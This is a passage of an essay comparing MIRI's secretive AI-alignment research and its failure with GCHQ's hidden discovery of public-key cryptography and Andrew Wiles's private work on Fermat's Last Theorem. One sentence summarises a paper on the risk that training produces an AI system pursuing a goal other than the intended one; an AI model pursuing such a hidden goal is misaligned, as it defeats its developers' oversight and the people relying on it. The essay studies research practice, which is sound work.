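### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

Looking back on 2018, MIRI called its progress on the new research "steady and significant", though much slower than it would have liked, partly because software is hard to develop. In late 2019 Soares again reported "steady progress" and said he felt less confused each week. He gave the example of noticing that order theory, the mathematics of ranking things, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He was disappointed not to have more exciting results already, but he expected some reasonably soon.

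In December 2020, MIRI published Soares's verdict that its unpublished research project had "largely failed". He said that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He wasn't sure whether MIRI had carried out the research badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others turned to different experiments.

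Which of these explanations is right matters a great deal to other researchers, because a better team might succeed if MIRI only carried the theory out badly, but nobody should waste years on it if the theory was wrong. MIRI didn't say what the theory was, so outsiders couldn't investigate, and someone who later had the same idea couldn't know that MIRI had already tried it. Public failures have been more useful to the field. For example, Will Sawin and Abram Demski's impossibility proof of 2013 showed the inventors of logical induction that they had to give something up.

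Soares's feeling of becoming less confused turned out to be a poor guide to whether the project would succeed. Outside readers might have been just as wrong, but MIRI's experience in 2020 suggests that more feedback would have helped. During the pandemic, many of its researchers moved to quieter places and lived in small groups. Their feedback still came only from colleagues, but MIRI reported that the new arrangement shortened their feedback cycles and led to more changes of direction, the biggest of which was giving up the 2017 project as its main focus.

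### The tiling paper

In his 2018 announcement, Soares mentioned in passing that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem. In a footnote, he promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", since he wasn't spending much time writing papers. Later that year, MIRI told donors that some of its recent public results were small compared with two forthcoming papers, Soares's on tiling and another called "The Inner Alignment Problem".

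The other paper came out in 2019 as *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors. It is about the danger that training an AI system for one goal will produce a system that pursues a different one. Soares's paper does not seem to have appeared. It is missing from MIRI's lists of highlighted publications for 2019 and 2020, though those were only selections. Demski reviewed earlier approaches to tiling in a 2024 call for collaborators and did not mention a solution by Soares. James Payor was still asking readers for references when he posted *Working through a small tiling result* in 2025.

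Nobody outside MIRI can therefore tell whether Soares had solved the problem. Löb's theorem rules out the most direct solution, so he must have weakened some requirement or changed some assumption, as Nik Weaver and Payor both did. Readers can't judge the result or build on it without knowing which. Soares's reasons for secrecy also seem weakest in this case. He had intended to publish the paper, and MIRI had announced it to donors, so he evidently didn't consider it too dangerous to publish. It seems to have remained unpublished mainly because writing papers was a low priority.

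### What people inside said about the secrecy

Jessica Taylor, who helped invent reflective oracles, worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In 2021 she wrote about her experience there in two LessWrong posts, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* and *Occupational Infohazards*. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a training organisation with close ties to MIRI.) She left before the 2018 announcement, so she saw only the beginning of the closed research.

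According to Taylor, researchers were not supposed to talk to each other about their work, because some had secret projects and would have had to admit this if asked. They were to talk instead to Soares, who would connect people working on similar things. MIRI also kept some mathematics about extortion and binding commitments secret, mostly without saying what harm it might do. Taylor wrote that her managers constantly urged her to consider the dangers of publishing but not of secrecy, and that secrecy seemed to matter more to them than making progress at a decent pace. She also considers the secrecy one of several causes of a severe mental health crisis she had.

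In a reply to her first post, Soares said he believed she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them. He felt she had misunderstood him on several points, and said this had happened regularly in their conversations. But neither of his two examples was about the secrecy rules.

LessWrong readers disagreed about whether those rules made sense. One thought it was crazy to keep secrets from your own colleagues, because people trying to solve a hard problem need to talk to each other. Another replied that military and intelligence organisations routinely tell people only what they need to know, since even trustworthy people sometimes make mistakes. That is a good reason to restrict access to a dangerous fact, but it fits badly with Soares's argument, because researchers who can't ask each other about their work get little benefit from working in private. The 2018 policy may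 have been meant partly to fix this. Soares wrote that it let researchers share ideas internally first and worry about the risks only before releasing them more widely.

Taylor complained more broadly that nobody could check MIRI's claims. MIRI also kept secret the information people needed to judge whether its secrecy was justified. She pointed out that secret knowledge can still be tested. In the 15th and 16th centuries, mathematicians kept their methods to themselves but used them to win public contests. MIRI could similarly have solved a problem that others had set, without revealing how. In 2018 Soares had acknowledged that MIRI could offer only weak demonstrations of this kind and that its case rested mostly on abstract arguments.

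Demski, who was at MIRI throughout this period and stayed until 2024, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that highly secretive work had left him feeling burned out. He said there was always an idea at MIRI that something would happen if they came up with a good enough result, but he never knew what. He thought the lack of outside feedback slowed secret research significantly, though he noted that some people at MIRI believed the opposite. He still thought people should keep some work private, roughly work on dangerous AI capabilities.

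Taylor and Demski give only two accounts, Taylor's written after a painful departure and Demski's after he lost his job. Soares, who reported freer thinking, was defending his own policy. MIRI researchers who liked the secrecy may also have said less about it in public. Still, Demski had no obvious reason to prefer open work except his experience of both open and secret research, and he kept working on the same problems openly.

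### Comparing the private and public research

| Year | MIRI's account of its main private project | Public work by MIRI's researchers and associates |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | "Steady and significant" progress, but slow | *Embedded Agency* |
| 2019 | "Steady progress", but disappointing results | *Risks from Learned Optimization* |
| 2020 | "Largely failed" | Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism |

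The public work looks much more successful. MIRI was especially happy with the research and discussion that *Risks from Learned Optimization* prompted elsewhere. A private paper could not have prompted them. Outsiders could also develop and correct infra-Bayesianism and Cartesian frames.

Comparing MIRI's private and public research is a poor test of secrecy, because the two differed in many other ways. The private team was trying to replace the basic method of modern AI, which would probably have been very hard in the open too. It also had to produce working software, while the public projects produced concepts and frameworks, which can look successful as soon as someone explains them clearly, even if they never lead anywhere. The private project had more engineers and depended on Soares and Yudkowsky's continued confidence, whereas MIRI let its mathematicians follow their own taste.

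The records are also unequal, because MIRI chose what to release and warned that its public work did not represent its research as a whole. The private research may have produced valuable undisclosed results, or its public summaries may have been too generous. In 2018 Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that MIRI's decision was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences. The decision generated very little data, because the people who could have supplied it were working under the policy.

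The comparison doesn't show that secrecy made the project fail. There is better evidence that secrecy prevented other people from learning anything from the failure, because that follows from what MIRI withheld, regardless of why the project failed.

### The turn to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans, while supporting agent foundations and what was left of the 2017 project on a smaller scale. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's leaders thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time. They had also found the public and politicians more willing to listen since the release of ChatGPT. For example, the majority leader had opened a US Senate forum on AI by asking participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

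MIRI now hoped to persuade governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Yudkowsky and Soares had come to think that people should find ways to enhance their own intelligence before attempting technical alignment. One colleague disagreed, arguing that MIRI was still best at research and that its experience with agent foundations could help regulators develop safety standards.

Bourgon had said that MIRI would continue its research and expand the team, but by the summer MIRI had closed the agent foundations group. Demski had spent much of the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the decision, and he lost his job. Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, who had also worked on theory for MIRI, remained active in the field.

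Demski asked readers to fund him directly through Patreon, a website for regular small donations. He planned to write more on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and to hold more of his research calls in public.

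## Closed theory groups outside AI: British cryptography and Wiles's proof

MIRI's main private project failed, but other theorists have succeeded in private. In the early 1970s, three employees of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, found the essentials of public-key cryptography, which now protects online banking and shopping. Academics published the same ideas later. From 1986 to 1993, the Princeton mathematician Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem and hid this from almost everyone he knew.

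### An idea that seemed impossible

In the 1960s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and distributing keys was becoming hugely expensive for the armed forces. James Ellis of GCHQ's Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG) recalled in an internal 1987 paper, *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, that everyone, including him, had thought it obvious that secure communication required some shared secret. So nobody had a reason to look for an alternative.

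He changed his mind after reading a wartime report from the Bell Telephone company. The report proposed that the person receiving a phone call add noise to the line and then subtract it. Only the receiver could do this, because only they knew the noise. An eavesdropper would hear nothing useful, even though the two callers had never shared a secret.

One night in bed, Ellis wondered whether ordinary encryption could work this way, and within minutes he had proved that in principle it could. Suppose there are three enormous tables that anyone may consult. The recipient picks a secret number k, looks it up in the first table and sends the entry, x, to the sender. The sender looks up x together with the message p in the second table and sends back the entry, z. The recipient then looks up z together with k in the third table, which is designed to give p. If the tables are large and random enough,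 nobody can work backwards from x to k, so only the recipient can read the message.

Nobody could build such tables, so someone had to find calculations that did the same job. According to *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008), GCHQ's chief mathematician saw no objection in principle in 1969 but couldn't think of a way to do it. Ellis reported his proof in January 1970, and over the next three years several studies by mathematicians and engineers produced nothing useful.

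Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in 1973 after giving up a doctorate in number theory. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he recalled that his mentor, Nick Patterson, had described the problem to him in very mathematical terms. Cocks saw that he needed an operation that was easy to do but hard to undo, thought of multiplying two large primes, and worked out the basis of a method that evening. He had been there about six weeks, and he thinks it helped that he didn't know how many people had already failed.

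### Cocks's method with small numbers

Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, set out the full recipe. With the primes 5 and 7, it works like this:

1. The recipient keeps 5 and 7 secret and sends out their product, 35.
2. The sender wants to send the number 12. She raises 12 to the power 35, divides by 35 and sends the remainder, which is 3.
3. The recipient finds a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when he multiplies it by 5 and divides by 7 − 1 = 6. This number is 5, because 5 × 5 = 25. He also finds one that leaves a remainder of 1 when he multiplies it by 7 and divides by 5 − 1 = 4. This is 3, because 7 × 3 = 21.
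4. He calculates 3⁵ = 243, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7, and 3³ = 27, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.
5. The only number below 35 with both of these remainders is 12.

This works because of a much older result of Fermat's. If 7 doesn't divide a number, then its sixth power leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Between them, the sender and recipient have raised 12 to the power 35 × 5 = 175, which is 29 × 6 + 1. Each of the 29 sixth powers leaves a remainder of 1, so the result has the same remainder as 12. The same argument works for 5.

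An eavesdropper sees 35 and 3 but needs the two primes. The number 35 is easy to factorise, but Cocks estimated that the work grows roughly with the fourth root of the product, so a 100-digit product would take about 10²⁵ steps.

Malcolm Williamson, Cocks's friend since childhood, also worked at GCHQ. He found a different method by January 1974 and a simpler one that autumn. In the simpler method, two people know a number x, and one picks a secret number a while the other picks a secret number b. They send each other xᵃ and xᵇ, and each raises what they receive to their own secret power. Both now have xᵃᵇ, which they can use as a key.

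Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT, knew nothing of this when they made the same discoveries:

| Idea | At GCHQ | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption is possible without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
| Multiplying primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 |
| Exchanging powers of x | Williamson, autumn 1974, written up in August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |
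| Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message | No solution until Ellis saw the public one | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

### Doubts inside GCHQ

Only three people made the discoveries, but they belonged to a much larger closed community. Ellis thought such communities gave cryptographers enough contact with each other to ensure quality. Cocks told Chalkdust that people at GCHQ were more willing than academics to share half-finished ideas, because they wanted a solution and didn't much care whose it was. By Jessica Taylor's account, MIRI, by contrast, discouraged colleagues from discussing their work with each other.

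Patterson and other colleagues improved Williamson's method by pointing out that it would work with a wider range of number systems than he had first considered. But nobody could settle his main worry, which was that he had no proof the method was secure. In August 1976, he admitted in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976) that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" because of this, which was one reason he had taken so long to write the report. He asked readers to look for a flaw in one suspicious feature, left a choice of parameters to someone who knew more number theory, and regretted that he couldn't follow the relevant public research on how hard functions are to compute.

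The journalist Duncan Campbell quoted this passage in 1999. In *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, he argued that Williamson, unlike an academic, could not ask the best experts anywhere in the world. That is true, although GCHQ did have Cocks, who knew number theory, and no expert could have given Williamson the proof he wanted, because nobody has yet proved that factorising large numbers has to be hard.

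Public researchers, however, supplied much of what he was missing, partly by attacking each other's methods. For example, Hellman and Ralph Merkle based a system on the problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total, which is very hard in general. But their system used specially constructed lists, which allowed Shamir to show in 1982 how to break it. Public researchers also worked out what it means for a method to be secure. In 1984 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali described a system and proved that breaking it was as hard as solving a recognised problem in number theory. Cocks considers such proofs fundamental to the subject, partly because they force people to state exactly which security properties they are claiming.

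The closed British group found methods that worked, while public researchers developed the definitions and proofs that let people judge those methods. This may be the most important part of the history for agent foundations, which mostly lacks agreed definitions.

### What GCHQ did with the discovery

CESG investigated how to build the system and preferred Williamson's method to Cocks's for engineering reasons. Williamson estimated that one exchange would take a small computer about five minutes and produce 1,600 bits of key, enough for roughly 200 characters of text. The agency decided that the technology was too expensive, shared the ideas with allied intelligence services and debated whether to patent them.

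Campbell wrote that GCHQ had let its discovery stagnate and that its mathematicians never understood its significance. By contrast, he wrote, an American designer of systems for verifying arms control treaties learned about digital signatures from *Scientific American* and started work at once. By 1986 the United States had placed sealed boxes using Rivest, Shamir and Adleman's method around a Soviet nuclear test site. Cocks, though, thinks GCHQ was right about the cost at the time. His history supports him, since commercial products appeared only from about 1985, years after the methods became public. Secrecy probably did little harm to GCHQ's own communications in the 1970s. It did more harm by keeping the idea from people who had uses for it that GCHQ had not considered, including the treaty verifiers.

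According to Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, GCHQ was about to reveal the work in 1987 but grew cautious after a retired intelligence officer published an embarrassing memoir. It made the work public in December 1997, a month after Ellis died. Diffie had met Ellis in 1982, and The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars* reports that Ellis told him "you did more with it than we did" but otherwise kept the secret.

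The historian Judith Field complained in 1999 that CESG had released only retyped papers, so nobody could confirm that they were unaltered. Diffie nevertheless accepted that the claim was probably correct. In *Front doors and strong locks*, GCHQ's director Hannigan (2016) announced the release of facsimiles of two of Ellis's 1970 papers, which met part of Field's objection.

GCHQ was much more open by then. Cocks had learned of the MIT discovery by chance from a magazine, and when he later became chief mathematician, he pushed for closer links with universities because his staff couldn't keep up with academic research on their own. The agency also published a failed design for quantum-resistant encryption so that other researchers could learn from it, which MIRI has not done for its 2017 project.

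### Seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ if n is greater than 2. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet completed an argument linking it to elliptic curves, which have equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b. According to a conjecture from the 1950s, every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is "modular", meaning that it corresponds to a certain kind of highly symmetric function. Ribet showed that a counterexample to Fermat's theorem would produce an elliptic curve that wasn't modular. Proving the conjecture for a class of curves that included this one would therefore prove the theorem.

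Wiles started work as soon as he heard. He explained in NOVA's *Solving Fermat* that he kept the work secret because anything to do with the theorem attracted too much interest, and spectators would have destroyed his concentration. He told his wife about it on their honeymoon. Ribet knew of no one else who had worked for so long without discussing his progress.

But Wiles kept reading and going to conferences. In *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem* (Wiles 1995), he names the published work he relied on at each stage. He also gave one part of the problem to a doctoral student, Ramakrishna, in 1989. In 1991 his former supervisor, John Coates, told him about a new paper by Matthias Flach, and Wiles dropped his own approach and began extending Flach's. In May 1993 a sentence in a paper by Barry Mazur gave him the idea he needed for the remaining curves.

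By January 1993, Wiles wanted an expert to check his extension of Flach's method. NOVA's *The Proof* (1997) describes how he confided in Nick Katz, a colleague at Princeton, and announced a lecture course called "Calculations on Elliptic Curves" so that Katz could hear the argument without making anyone suspicious. The graduate students did not know what the calculations were for and soon stopped coming, which left Katz as the only listener. Neither man noticed a mistake. Wiles told one more colleague, Peter Sarnak, that spring and announced the proof in Cambridge in June.

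Katz and others then refereed the manuscript. Katz spent July and August going through it line by line and emailed Wiles questions once or twice a day. Wiles's answers to one question didn't satisfy Katz, and by the end of September Wiles knew that his extension of Flach's method had a real gap. Katz had missed the gap when he heard the same argument in the spring, so the small number of people involved doesn't fully explain why the private check failed. A listener can follow the general idea of a lecture without testing every step, but a referee has to test them all.

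### How Wiles and Taylor closed the gap

Wiles spent the autumn trying to repair the argument. Richard Taylor, his former student, joined him in January 1994, but by the end of August an alternative approach had also failed. Taylor still wasn't convinced that the original argument was beyond repair, so Wiles took one last look, if only to state precisely what was wrong with it. On 19 September he suddenly saw how to complete the approach he had dropped in 1991.

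The repair used ideas that had reached Wiles since he stopped working in secret. At the Cambridge conference, Ehud de Shalit had explained a result to him that proved essential. Henri Darmon had encouraged him to present part of the older approach, and while doing so in a lecture at Princeton, Wiles had switched almost unconsciously to the prime numbers that the repair needed. Darmon had also advised him to reconsider the approach itself. Wiles paid no attention to this advice, though he later thought it had influenced him.

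Wiles and Taylor proved the missing step in a separate paper. When they released both manuscripts on 25 October, *update on Fermat's Last Theorem* (Rubin, 1994) reported that the new argument was much shorter than the old one, and that Gerd Faltings had apparently simplified it further after seeing it. Taylor and three others announced a proof of the full conjecture in 1999.

Wiles, however, had loved his seven years of private work, and he told NOVA that he did not want to do mathematics in such an exposed way again. For him at least, privacy helped with concentration, as Soares thought it would at MIRI. But he did not need to keep the finished argument from readers to get that benefit.

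### Literature, problem and test

Both cases are famous because they succeeded. A mathematician who spent seven years on a secret proof and failed might never tell anyone, so these stories show that closed theory work can succeed but not how often it does. They also show what it had to draw on:

| | GCHQ | Wiles | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published literature | Number theory, but little on cryptography | Decades of closely related work | Logic, probability, game theory and decision theory |
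| Agreed problem | From 1970, find calculations that do the job of Ellis's tables | Prove a well-known conjecture | Only in some areas |
| Clear test | The recipient can read the message, but nobody can prove that an eavesdropper can't | A complete proof | Yes for theorems, no for most definitions |

Wiles could use other people's ideas for seven years without sharing his own because number theory was a large field and almost everyone else in it was publishing. If Flach and Mazur had been equally secretive, he would have had much less to work with. Agent foundations can also draw on older subjects, but few people work on its own problems. So when MIRI stopped publishing most of its results, it withheld much of the literature that the next person would have needed.

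Ellis is a partial counterexample, because he had neither an agreed problem nor much literature. He privately overturned an assumption everyone in his field shared, which is close to what Soares meant by deconfusion. But people already agreed on what secure communication was, so Ellis could prove at once that his idea was possible. A new recruit made it practical nearly four years later.

Some work in agent foundations meets all three conditions, including logical induction, whose inventors needed little outside help. Critch's theorem about proofs of limited length also answered an exact question. But no proof can settle whether an agent should take the box with the bomb, and Soares judged MIRI's private project partly by whether he felt less confused. Wiles, by contrast, had satisfied himself by eleven the next morning that his repair worked, and other mathematicians could then check it.
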